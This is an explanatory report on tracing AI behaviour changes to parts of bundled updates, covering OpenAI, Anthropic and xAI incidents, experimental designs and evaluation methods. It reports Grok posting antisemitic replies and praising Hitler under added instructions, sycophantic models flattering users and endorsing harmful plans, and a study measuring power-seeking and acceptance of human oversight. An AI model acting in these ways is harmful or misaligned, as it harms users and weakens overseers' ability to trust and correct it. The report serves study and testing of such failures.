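OpenAI published little that would help readers weigh this benefit against the loss of accuracy. According to Infobae, the AI news site Mixed pointed out that OpenAI's note on the update contains no sample conversations and no comparison of how often each version flatters. Readers therefore have several measurements of what got worse but none of the intended improvement.

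The drop in accuracy mainly affects free users, who could not choose to keep the 7 October version. OpenAI has said that more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness each week, Search Engine Journal reports. Earlier in 2026, the company had promoted GPT-5.5 Instant as giving free users health answers comparable to those of its best models. A two-point fall on HealthBench can't be converted into a number of people harmed, but with so many users, even a small rise in errors could affect a large number of answers.

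## Overlapping changes to services that were already running

Releasing changes separately, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Luna, makes it easier to tell which change caused an effect, but only if the effects of one change are clear before the next begins. Companies also adjust settings, instructions and servers between model releases, and several of these adjustments can reach the same users at once.

### GPT-5.2's thinking time and tone

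Between 10 January and 10 February 2026, OpenAI repeatedly adjusted GPT-5.2 Thinking and GPT-5.2 Instant in ChatGPT. Paying users can set how long Thinking spends on a question. The release notes from OpenAI give these dates:

| Date | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Instant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 January | Less time at Standard and Light, and by mistake at Extended | No change |
| 22 January | No change | More conversational system prompt |
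| 3 February | Slightly less time at Standard again | No change |
| 4 February | Extended back to its earlier level | No change |
| 10 February | No change | More measured tone, clearer advice |

Extended therefore ran below its intended level for 25 days. OpenAI had changed a setting on one model and an instruction on the other, but someone who used both could have mistaken the two changes for a new model. Suppose a lawyer used Extended to check contracts and Instant to draft emails. In late January her contract checks became shallower and her emails chattier, so she could reasonably have concluded that OpenAI had released a friendlier but less careful model. When the checks improved on 5 February, she could have concluded that OpenAI had corrected that model.

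A Standard user who read on 4 February that OpenAI had restored thinking time might have mistakenly expected better answers, because OpenAI had cut Standard's thinking time again the day before. Some people also switched models without choosing to, because ChatGPT can select Instant automatically (The Decoder, *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality*, 2026).

OpenAI also made GPT-5.2 40% faster in the API in early February. In davidbarker's Hacker News thread, *GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex are now 40% faster*, one user suspected that the speedup came from reduced reasoning. Answering on OpenAI's behalf, tedsanders said that each token now took less time and that the weights and quality had not changed. A third user objected that the complaint had been about ChatGPT, not the API. Both sides could be right, since OpenAI had cut thinking time in ChatGPT without changing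 the weights.

Timing the answers cannot show whether tokens came faster or the model reasoned less, because both shorten the wait. A user in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 Extended thinking webchat has unworkably slow token (4 tps) generation* saw thinking time at the Heavy setting fall from 30 minutes to between 10 and 15, and could not tell which was responsible. If tokens had come 40% faster, 30 minutes of thinking would have taken about 21, so speed alone would not explain the drop. However, the user was comparing similar tasks, not identical ones, and ChatGPT was having technical problems that day.

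A fault also coincided with the Instant update of 10 February. According to a status report by OpenAI (2026), conversations on paid plans failed more often than usual for 105 minutes that morning because demand for GPT-5.2 exceeded capacity. A subscriber who tried the new Instant during that time might have blamed the update for the failures.

### Three faults in serving Claude

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain that the answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes this to faults in serving, the computers and software that run a finished model and return its answers. Such faults can make a model seem less capable even if its weights stay the same.

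| Fault | Models and dates | Share of traffic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Requests went to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4, from 5 August; fix began on 4 September | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Stray characters and syntax errors | Opus 4 and 4.1, 25–28 August; Sonnet 4, 25 August–2 September | Not published |
| Likeliest token sometimes dropped | Haiku 3.5, from late August to 4 September; probably Opus 3 until 12 September; possibly Sonnet 4 | Not published |

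The first fault sent some ordinary requests to servers that Anthropic was preparing for a context window of a million tokens. The context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers misdirected many more requests, and the share affected peaked at 16% on 31 August. The share was much lower for customers who used Claude through other companies' cloud services, never exceeding 0.18% on Amazon's and staying below 0.0004% on Google's.

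About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, in this period had at least one misrouted message. Misrouting a small share of requests can affect many users. If someone sends 50 requests (an invented number) and each has an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, the chance that at least one is misrouted is 1 − 0.992⁵⁰, or about 33%. The real chances were not independent, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some people got many bad answers while others got none.

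The second fault came from misconfigured servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. These servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an answer to an English question might have a Thai word in the middle.

The third fault was in a fast, approximate method of finding the most likely tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results. Claude chooses each token at random from the most likely candidates. Anthropic's software calculated the probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, the program that translates code for the chips, converted some steps to 32-bit numbers. Different parts of the system could then rank different tokens as most likely, and the most likely token sometimes disappeared from the candidates. Anthropic had noticed one form of this problem in December 2024 and added a workaround. In August 2025 it fixed the mismatch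 and removed the workaround, which exposed the fault in the approximate method.

This was an interaction, as defined earlier, because the approximate method had done no noticeable harm while the workaround was in place, and removing the workaround would have been safe with an exact method, which Anthropic has since adopted. The bug was also hard to study because it appeared only with some model configurations and some batch sizes (a batch is the group of requests a chip handles together), and it could come or go when engineers turned on their debugging tools. Anthropic never reproduced it on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the change there as a precaution.

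Sonnet 4 was the only model that all three faults could have affected. On 31 August, one Sonnet 4 user might have received poor answers throughout a conversation, another might have seen a single stray word, and a third might have had no trouble. Even accurate reports from all three would not have pointed to a single cause. When complaints jumped on 29 August, Anthropic did not initially connect them to that day's routine change.

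Anthropic also denied that it ever reduces quality because of demand, the time of day or server load. Users had some reason to suspect that it did, since a fault that varies from hour to hour looks much like deliberate rationing. They have only Anthropic's word that the fault wasn't rationing, but the dates, traffic shares and code in the post make the denial more credible.

### Why Anthropic's evaluations missed the faults

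Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety tests and spot checks, and releases them to a small group first. It said its evaluations did not capture the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. For example, a model may make a syntax error, fix it after reading the error message and still pass a coding test, while a user notices the extra steps. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, especially those users had not reported.

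Anthropic also admitted relying too heavily on noisy evaluations. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model normally answers 80% of questions correctly and that misrouting a question lowers its chance of a correct answer by 20 percentage points. If 0.8% of questions are misrouted, the score falls by 0.16 points. Nobody would notice this on a 500-question test, where chance typically moves the score by about 1.8 points. If 16% are misrouted, the score falls by 3.2 points, which a single run could still easily miss. The score would not fall at all if engineers ran the test on correctly configured servers. Anthropic now plans to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve its users.

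### Claude Code in spring 2026

Complaints about Claude Code increased again in March 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, traces them to three changes to the product around the model. None of these changes affected developers who used the models directly through the API.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default effort, which controls how much the model reasons, from high to medium. At high effort, the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. Internal tests had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits at medium effort, but Anthropic gives no scores. It restored the higher default on 7 April after users said they preferred it.

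On 26 March, Anthropic introduced a change meant to save money for users who returned to a session after more than an hour. It was supposed to delete Claude's old reasoning once, but a bug made it do so on every later turn. Claude kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. The bug also stopped the system from reusing text it had already processed, which Anthropic believes is why some people reached their usage limits unusually fast.

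On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic removed the instruction four days later.

| Period in 2026 | Changes in effect |
| --- | --- |
| 4–26 March | Medium effort |
| 26 March–7 April | Medium effort and the deletion bug |
| 7–10 April | Deletion bug |
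| 10–16 April | None of the three |
| 16–20 April | Length limits |

Few users would have experienced this exact sequence. Anyone who had set the effort to high avoided the first problem, and anyone who never left a session idle for an hour avoided the second. The length limits arrived on the same day as Opus 4.7, so a programmer who switched to the new model that day and got worse code could easily have blamed the model.

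Only the length limits have a published measurement. Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt to test their effects, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop with the limits in place for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. InfoQ (2026) calls this a 3% drop in quality, which is too broad because the figure comes from one evaluation in a larger set. One of many evaluations may fall by chance, but chance is less likely when both models show the same drop. Anthropic had found no problems in a narrower set of evaluations that it ran over several weeks before the release. It says the limits did harm "in combination with other prompt changes", so part of the drop may come from interactions with those changes.

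These tests are better evidence about brevity than the Luna update because the model's weights stayed the same. But they concern coding, and a hard word limit is cruder than training a model to be concise.

Anthropic gives no figure for the harm done by the deletion bug, but an experiment with another company's model suggests it could have been large. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored poorly on a set of puzzle games when run with the benchmark's official software. Its score tripled with OpenAI's software, which kept the model's earlier reasoning and condensed long histories so that they still fitted. OpenAI enabled the two settings together, so the headline result does not show how much of the gain came from keeping the reasoning.

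Anthropic's engineers struggled to reproduce the deletion bug because of two unrelated experiments. One changed how messages queued on the company's internal servers. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

### A change in display and a missing suspect

A change in how Claude Code displayed reasoning had already made it harder to find a cause. In TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks*, AMD director Stellar Laurenzo reports that worse performance on complex tasks correlated strongly with the hiding of Claude's reasoning, which began in February. Laurenzo also found that Claude had started editing code straight away instead of researching the problem first.

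Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, who posts on Hacker News as bcherny, replied that the February change affected only the display. The model still reasoned, but the transcripts saved on users' computers no longer included the reasoning, so someone analyzing them could mistake hidden reasoning for missing reasoning. Laurenzo's correlation could be real even if hiding the reasoning didn't cause the decline.

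Laurenzo's analysis also estimated that thinking had fallen by about 67% by late February. Cherny named two changes that could have contributed. Adaptive thinking, which lets the model decide how long to reason, arrived with Opus 4.6 on 9 February. The medium default followed in early March, so only adaptive thinking came early enough to explain a fall in February.

In a later reply to another user, bcherny gave more direct evidence that adaptive thinking was at fault. Anthropic's records showed that every request in this user's sessions was set to high effort, so the medium default was not the cause. Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, including a software version number and a list of packages. The turns with deep reasoning were correct. This was one user's experience, and the invented answers might have been wrong even with more reasoning. Still, the pattern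 fits adaptive thinking better than any of the three changes in Anthropic's post-mortem, which does not list adaptive thinking as a cause.

Several users cancelled their subscriptions, and some said Anthropic's response to their complaints left them feeling "gaslit", according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic had announced the medium default in the program, but one programmer replying to Cherny said he learned of it only after the quality "nosedived", and lost perhaps a day's work as a result.

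### Grok's instructions in July 2025

On 8 July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". A few days later, xAI (2025) blamed old instructions and said the fault was independent of the underlying language model.

According to the statement, xAI changed some code at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, and this accidentally added a set of discarded instructions to the ones Grok received. xAI noticed the replies the next morning and switched Grok off on X at 3:13 pm, about 16 hours after the change. To find the wording responsible, it ran "multiple ablations and experiments" on the instructions, and it named three passages:

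- Grok should tell it like it is and was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- It should understand the "tone, context and language of the post" and reflect them.
- It should reply "just like a human" and keep the exchange engaging.

xAI says these lines led Grok to put engaging the user above its core values and to match the earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones. After deleting the added instructions, it simulated the threads that had set off the abuse and confirmed that the problem had gone.

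xAI's account is plausible, but the company published no test results, so outsiders cannot see how often Grok was abusive with each line or whether one line was enough by itself. Even a perfect ablation would show only that Grok would not have behaved this way in those threads without the instructions, and the same instructions might have led another model to make only a few rude jokes.

Musk gave two different explanations. On 9 July he wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). That is close to xAI's version. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI Apologizes for Grok's Antisemitic Rants That Praised Hitler* (2025) reports that on 12 July he complained of "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level" and said he had spent hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt.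 The second explanation is hard to reconcile with a fault unrelated to the model. Both could be partly right if the instructions brought out something the model had learned in training.

Musk had announced on 4 July that xAI had improved Grok "significantly", and the Daily Dot reports that users found strange replies going back to 5 July. A code change on 7 July cannot explain those replies. People went looking for them only after the scandal began, so they may have been odd in some other way, but xAI's statement does not mention the update Musk announced.

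The web pages Grok retrieved may also have influenced its answers. *No Grok No*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, examines a partisan answer about American politics and suggests that these pages mattered more than Grok's prompt. A chatbot that relies on a few web pages can change its answers when its search results change, even if the company alters nothing. That might explain a slanted answer about economic growth, but it is a weaker explanation for why Grok called itself MechaHitler.

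The best evidence for xAI's account may be its claim that no other service using a Grok model was affected. If one of those services ran the same weights without the added instructions, that would be strong evidence that the instructions were the cause, but xAI does not say whether any did. xAI also promised to publish the X chatbot's new system prompt, which would let outsiders check the official wording. But the July instructions entered through other code, so a published prompt might not have revealed them.

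## How to trace a behaviour change to one part of a release

A developer can trace a fault by building versions of a model with some of the changes left out and giving every version the same test. Outsiders can compare the versions a company has released and work out how much of the difference is noise.

### Testing every combination

Suppose a release combines a capability upgrade (C), a new tone (T) and image generation (I). The developer tests for one bad behaviour, praising a harmful plan, in versions with every combination of the changes. All the rates here are invented:

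| Changes included | Rate of bad behaviour |
| --- | --- |
| None | 4% |
| C | 4% |
| T | 6% |
| I | 5% |
| C and T | 6% |
| C and I | 5% |
| T and I | 13% |
| C, T and I | 13% |

The full release raises the rate by 9 points. Adding each change separately to the old model raises it by 2 points for T, 1 for I and none for C, which accounts for only 3 of the 9 points. Removing only T from the full release lowers the rate by 8 points, and removing only I lowers it by 7. Those reductions add up to 15 points, more than the full rise.

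The totals are wrong because T and I do extra harm together. This could happen if a friendlier model more readily agreed to illustrate a bad plan, then wrote praise to match the picture. If the effects of T and I simply added up, the version with both would have a rate of 4 + 2 + 1 = 7%. Its actual rate is 13%, so the interaction is 6 points:

13 − 6 − 5 + 4 = 6

*CONCORD-Rec* (2026), a study of a recommendation system, applies the same formula separately to each setting of a third change. Here the interaction is 6 points with or without C, so the capability upgrade doesn't affect it. OpenAI suspected an interaction of this kind in April 2025.

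The Shapley value, a method from game theory, divides the whole rise among the changes by averaging what each one adds across every possible order of adding them. Three changes have six possible orders. T adds 2 points in the three orders where it comes before I and 8 points in the three where it comes after, so its average is 5. The same method gives I 4 points and C 0.

| Method | C | T | I | Total |
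| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add each change alone | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Remove each change from the full release | 0 | 8 | 7 | 15 |
| Shapley value | 0 | 5 | 4 | 9 |

The Shapley values add up to the real rise because they split the interaction equally between T and I, but they don't predict how much removing either one would lower the rate. Removing the new tone would lower it from 13% to 5%, a drop of 8 points, although T's Shapley value is only 5. A developer deciding what to remove should use the measured rates, which show that dropping either T or I would fix most of the problem.

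The eight versions don't always require eight training runs. If the tone came from the system prompt and a separate model made the pictures, only the capability upgrade would be in the chat model's weights. Two trained models would then be enough, because the developer could switch the prompt and the image tool on and off. If all three changes involved training, the developer would need to train seven new models, or six if it already had the full release.

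### How many conversations the test needs

Small differences between low rates are expensive to measure. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), the number of trials for each version is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. Telling 4% from 6% takes about 1,860 independent trials per version, or nearly 15,000 for all eight. Telling 4% from 5%, the effect of image generation alone, takes about 6,740 per version. The full release's rise from 4% to 13% would show up with only about 150. A developer can therefore discover that a release has a fault long before it has enough data to say which part is responsible.

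Independent trials are also hard to get, because a model tends to give similar answers to similar questions. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, asked each question in six wordings and found that the similarity of the answers multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three. At worst, a test that needs 1,860 independent trials would need about 5,600 replies. Writing more questions helps more than collecting extra answers to the same ones.

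Testing every combination is efficient because each conversation counts in several comparisons. With 1,860 trials per version, the developer can compare 7,440 conversations that had the new tone with 7,440 that did not. Interactions are harder to measure because they depend on four rates, each with its own error. Measuring an interaction of 2 points between T and I would take about 4,400 trials in each of the four versions without C.

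The number of versions doubles with each added change. Three changes require eight versions and ten require 1,024, which at 1,860 trials each would take about 1.9 million conversations. An automated test might be able to run that many conversations, but no company is likely to train 1,024 versions of a large model.

### Testing only some of the combinations

A fractional design tests a balanced subset of the combinations. This saves training runs but makes some effects impossible to tell apart, which statisticians call aliasing.

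Suppose the developer can afford only four of the eight versions and picks C alone, T alone, I alone and all three together. Each change is present in two of them and absent from the other two. The average effect of C would then appear to be

(4 + 13) ÷ 2 − (6 + 5) ÷ 2 = 3 points

C has no effect in this example, but it appears to increase the bad behaviour because one of the two versions that contain it also has both T and I. If the developer had tested the other four versions, C would have appeared to reduce the bad behaviour by 3 points. To correct either mistake, the developer would have to test more combinations, because more conversations from the same versions would not help.

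Fractional designs are more useful when there are more changes to test, because interactions among many changes at once are often small. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) describes a test of four aids for an AI agent that sets up scientific software. The researchers ran eight of the 16 combinations, chosen so that they could tell the effect of a single aid from the interaction of two. Their results predicted that one of the combinations they had left out would be best, so they ran that one too. A company could similarly add a test of the version it plans to release.

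For ten changes, standard designs can use 32 versions to separate the effect of each change from the interactions between pairs, or 128 to also separate those interactions from each other. Both numbers assume that interactions of three or more changes are negligible. To train fewer versions, a team can test all combinations of the most suspicious changes and add others only where they might matter. For example, *CONCORD-Rec* trained all eight combinations of three changes but added a fourth only to the best version and the most informative comparisons.

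In *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, Sengupta (2026) tested five published improvements to language models using a fractional design, which covered 16 of the 32 possible combinations. He trained a small model with each of these 16 combinations, using about 51 million active parameters (the weights used for each token). He then measured each version's loss, which is how badly it predicted the next token, so lower is better.

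When Sengupta added only an extra gate to the part of the model that relates words to one another, the loss fell by 0.019. But averaged over the 16 combinations, the gate raised the loss by 0.0018, well within the margin of error of 0.0043. A company that tested the gate only by itself would have kept it. Sengupta warns against concluding that the best model, which had all five changes, would improve without the gate, because he did not train that version.

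The effects of the other four improvements mostly added up. Some pairs of changes appeared to interact, and the same pattern returned when he repeated the runs. But he could not separate each of these effects from an interaction among the other three changes, so he could not be sure that the pair was responsible. His results concern prediction in a tiny model, so they don't show how common interactions are in the behaviour of a commercial chatbot.

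### Why the training runs need repeating

Retraining alone can change a model, as it may have done with GPT-6 Luna, and running more test conversations doesn't remove that variation. Suppose that repeating a training run typically moves the rate of bad behaviour by 1 point (another invented figure). The difference between one model of each version would then typically vary by about 1.4 points. A 2-point effect would be hard to distinguish from that variation, and detecting it reliably would take at least four training runs of each version.

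Testing every combination also reduces this problem. One run of each of the eight versions gives the developer four models with the new tone and four without it. The 6-point interaction would be about four times its standard error, so it would probably be detectable without any repeats. But the developer has to repeat at least some runs to measure the training noise.

Sengupta repeated every combination from a second random starting point. Before the repeats, he had estimated the typical variation between runs from the spread of his results, at about 0.020. The repeats showed that it was only 0.0036. With the first estimate, three of the five improvements clearly helped. The repeats revealed that a fourth also helped, along with several interactions that he had mistaken for noise.

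*From Intent to Improvement* (2026) describes a case in which the noise was too large. The researchers removed the five components of their training-data search system one at a time. After each removal, they trained models on the data the system found, in nine combinations of subject and starting model. Removing a component had to change average accuracy by roughly 2 points to stand out from the noise, and the largest change was 1.85 points, so the researchers drew no conclusion about what any single component contributed after training.

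The developer should also run every version on the same servers at the same time. Kaplan found that readings of an unchanged model differed by up to about 3 points between servers, more than the effect of T alone in the example. Without this precaution, faults like the overlapping ones in Claude in August 2025 could affect one version and not another.

### Separating style from substance in votes

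Users may prefer a new model because its answers are longer or better laid out. LMArena, the organisation behind Chatbot Arena, has a statistical method called style control for estimating how much such features matter. LMSYS introduced the method in August 2024 in *Does style matter?*, and Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang explain how it works in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*.

Chatbot Arena normally gives each model a strength score. The difference between two scores predicts how often one model will beat the other, using a formula called the Bradley–Terry model. Style control adds terms for length and for the numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. With only the length term, the prediction is

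log-odds that A wins = strength of A − strength of B + g × (length of A − length of B) ÷ (length of A + length of B)

The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. The number g measures how much voters reward length, and the method estimates it from the votes together with the strength scores. Dividing by the combined length makes 20 extra tokens count for more in a short answer than in a long one.

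Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a new version beats the old one in 60% of votes, which is a log-odds of about 0.4. Its answers average 500 tokens and the old version's average 300, so the length term is 200 ÷ 800 = 0.25. If g were 0.8, length would account for 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 of the 0.4. The new version would then win about 55% of votes if both gave equally long answers.

Li and colleagues found that length mattered much more than formatting. With style control, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. This is good evidence that voters' preferences correlated with style, but it doesn't prove that style caused all of the change in ranking. A model that explains its reasoning may write longer, better answers, and adjusting for length can then remove some of the real improvement. The adjustment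 can also hide a loss if a new version is shorter because it leaves out warnings, since its lower score may be attributed to style.

Tone is even harder to separate from substance. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* adds emoji count and a five-step scale from very negative to very positive to style control. But these don't measure agreement with the user, because a model can correct a mistake or endorse a terrible plan in either a cheerful or a sober tone. Style control attributes everything it doesn't measure to the model's strength, so if voters like being agreed with, a sycophantic model could score highly on "substance".

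Arena, formerly LMArena, acknowledges that its sentiment results are observational and that positive answers may simply be better. A randomised trial would be more convincing. A company could write one answer in two styles, check that both versions contain the same facts, and show each user one at random. Li and colleagues said they hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting.

### What outsiders can learn from released versions

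Outsiders can compare two snapshots if the company keeps both available. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Many people shared the results as evidence that GPT-4 had got worse.

"How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?" compares the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The models were asked whether 1,000 numbers were prime and told to reason step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran and passed their tests without editing fell from 52% to 10%.

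The June version of GPT-4 put formatting marks around its code, which stopped it from running as submitted. When the researchers removed everything that was not code, 70% of the June programs passed, compared with 52% in March, so the programs themselves had not got worse. The change in presentation would still have caused a real problem for anyone whose software ran the code automatically.

An experiment with the prompt helps to explain the fall in mathematics. Chen and colleagues asked the prime questions both with and without the instruction to reason step by step:

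| GPT-4 version | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 2023 | 59.6% | 84.0% |
| June 2023 | 51.0% | 51.1% |

A developer would run this kind of test with two changes, but here one of them is in the prompt, so anyone can make it. The June version did 33 points worse with the instruction but only about 9 points worse without it, so most of the loss came from its failure to follow the instruction. Its answers averaged about four characters, down from 638, because it usually answered only yes or no.

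In Normal Tech's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) argued that the study showed a change in behaviour, not a loss of ability. A model can keep a skill but need a different prompt to use it. They also noted that the first version of the prime test contained only primes. When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". They concluded that neither version could really test for primes.

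The 1,000 questions come from a later version of the study, in which half the numbers were composite. The March version still scored 84%, which seems to contradict Narayanan and Kapoor. The choice of numbers probably explains the difference. Chen and colleagues picked composites at random, many of which are even or end in 5, while Narayanan and Kapoor left out any number with a factor below 30. The March version apparently spotted easy composites and guessed "prime" for the rest. The June version did not show this modest skill with the same prompt.

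The study also shows why a comparison needs a measure of random variation. Between March and June, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers to an opinion survey changed. When the researchers ran the same version twice, only 2.8% of answers differed for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. Random variation therefore can't explain most of the change.

### A calibrated test for drift

Kaplan's October 2026 study includes this check. He tested two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, for changes in tendencies such as seeking more power or resources than a task required. To see whether the test could detect a known change, he trained copies of the models on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful.

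He first ran a null test, sampling each model twice and comparing it with itself. The true difference is zero, so any difference the test finds is noise. On the self-interest questions, the 95% confidence interval wrongly excluded zero in two of 40 combinations of model and settings, the number expected by chance.

The test's resolution, the smallest change it would detect 80% of the time, ranged from about 3 to 11 percentage points on the questions about self-interest and accepting human oversight. Halving it takes four times as many questions. Rare behaviours need much larger samples. Kaplan calculates that telling a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each version. If a smaller test finds no change, that may only mean the test was too small to detect one.

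Kaplan also used a control that would help with bundled updates. He compared the models trained on harmful advice with copies trained on the same number of correct answers, because harmless training can change a model too. Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests fell 19 points after training on correct advice alone. If he had compared the models trained on harmful advice only with the original model, he would have blamed the harmful advice for some of that drop.

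His results contain an unusually clear interaction. The figures below, which combine several of his experiments, show how often Qwen gave answers on self-interest that he counted as safe:

| Training | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct advice only | 96.6% | 87.8% |
| 75% harmful advice | About 95% | About 57% |

Harmful training made almost no difference while the model reasoned before answering, and switching off reasoning lowered the correctly trained copy's score by about 9 points. Together, the two changes lowered the score by about 39 points, roughly 29 of which came from the interaction between them. If a company had retrained a model this way and later shortened its thinking time, users would have noticed the harm only after the second change and would probably have blamed that change. Testing with reasoning both on and off would have revealed the problem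 earlier.

Kaplan tested small models and caused the drift himself. He did not test closed models or their providers' updates. An outsider could ask a commercial model the same questions, but could not train the control copy needed to identify which part of an update caused the drift.

In *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should explain how an update changed the model internally. Most existing tools examine one version at a time. They might show that a medical model now gives weight to the word "mild" when it advises against urgent care, but not whether it already did so before the update. The researchers propose methods that treat the old version, the new version and the change between them as a single problem.

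One proposed list sets out ten requirements for explaining a behaviour change. One is a placebo control, which checks that the difference comes from the particular change rather than from further training in general. Another is that the explanation must predict something an experiment could prove wrong, such as that altering one internal feature will reverse the behaviour. Researchers should also check the versions saved during training to find out when the behaviour began.

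Kaplan's results support requiring a placebo. Training Qwen on correct advice alone shifted its internal "power-seeking" reading about twice as much as harmful content then shifted it further, although the model trained on correct advice did not give more self-interested answers. Without the control, a researcher could have mistaken this shift for a dangerous change. Saved versions of a model would help less when many reward signals act throughout the same training run, because knowing when the behaviour changed would not identify the signal responsible. Ciaperoni and colleagues offer preliminary evidence for their approach, and many of the tools they discuss need access to the weights.

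### When the judge may have changed

Many of these tests use one AI model, the judge, to grade another. If the scores fall, either the product has got worse or the judge has become stricter. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates the two with a fixed set of answers that people have already graded. The judge grades these answers again at regular intervals. A change in the product can't affect them, so if the judge's marks move away from the human ones, the judge has changed.

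Li tested this by replacing one judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with another, Gemini 3.5 Flash. The method identified a changed judge in all 60 runs. In a harder test with stricter grading instructions, it was right in 110 of 120 runs. If both alarms go off close together, it attributes the change to the judge by design, so it could miss a product that got worse at the same time.

Li also found that monitoring a judge by running a test at the 5% level every time a new result arrives, a common method, raised a false alarm in 75% of the trials in which nothing had changed. Each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so 14 independent tests have about an even chance of producing at least one. Li's method limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often someone checks.

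*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (Liu, June 2026) shows how difficult it is to attribute a behaviour change to a silent update. DeepSeek-chat answered questions with various prompting strategies, GPT-4o judged the answers, and a program favoured the strategies whose answers GPT-4o preferred. Liu measured how much practice on one type of task changed the strategies chosen for another, with zero meaning no change.

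In May the scores in eight runs averaged 1.18 and ranged from 0.74 to 1.74. In June all eight were exactly zero. Liu concludes that the only plausible explanation is a silent update to GPT-4o.

The gap between the two batches is so large that eight runs are enough to rule out chance as the reason for it. But the runs in each batch shared a connection, a program and a period of time, so they amount to one comparison between May and June. More runs under the same conditions would not have shown which possible change was responsible.

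Several causes remain possible. Liu requested a dated snapshot, which should not have changed, through a reseller called api2d. The reseller could have sent the requests to a different model or returned faulty replies. The paper also gives no version date for DeepSeek-chat, so the model that wrote the answers may have changed while the judge stayed the same.

The exact zeros suggest a technical fault. The program chose strategies partly at random and DeepSeek's answers varied, so even a judge with no preferences should have produced small differences. If the program never received GPT-4o's verdicts and left the strategies unchanged, every score would be exactly zero. Elsewhere in the paper, Liu excludes a GPT-4o result as a data error because it has zeros for both preference and accuracy. The June batch may have had the same problem, so it is worth inspecting the original replies.

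On 27 June Liu repeated the experiment through another service, DMXAPI, and the effect returned. If an update had caused the zeros, OpenAI would have had to reverse it within weeks or run different versions for different customers. A fault at the first reseller seems more likely. Liu describes a DMXAPI run as a completed replication on the official API, but states in the paper's limitations that no such replication was attempted.

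The June replies and error logs could show whether GPT-4o returned usable verdicts. To test for a silent update, Liu would have needed to send the same saved answers both directly to OpenAI and through the reseller, on the same days in both months. If the verdicts changed on both routes, an update to GPT-4o would be the likely cause. If they changed only through the reseller, the reseller would be at fault.

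## What testing before and after release should catch

A company can make comparisons like these before a launch as well as after a complaint. To do so, it has to decide before seeing any scores which failures to look for and which results would stop the release. OpenAI ran many tests on the April 2025 update, but none of them could have blocked its release for sycophancy.

### A plan for one update

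A company preparing an update with better science skills, a friendlier tone and a new image generator could test for six kinds of failure. The limits in the last column are examples, and a medical service would need stricter ones than a game.

| Failure | Test | Comparison | Stop the launch if |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lost accuracy | Several thousand factual questions, some from conversations in which users reported errors | Previous version, same questions | The company cannot rule out a loss of more than 1 point |
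| Sycophancy | Long conversations in which the user defends a false belief or a harmful plan | Previous version, and early replies against late ones | Undeserved agreement rises, overall or towards the end |
| Changed refusals | Harmful requests and similar-looking harmless ones | Previous version, request by request | The model helps with more harmful requests, or refuses over 1 point more harmless ones |
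| Refused in text, fulfilled as an image | The same request for a written answer and for a picture | The written answer, and the previous product | A picture gives dangerous details that the written answer withheld |
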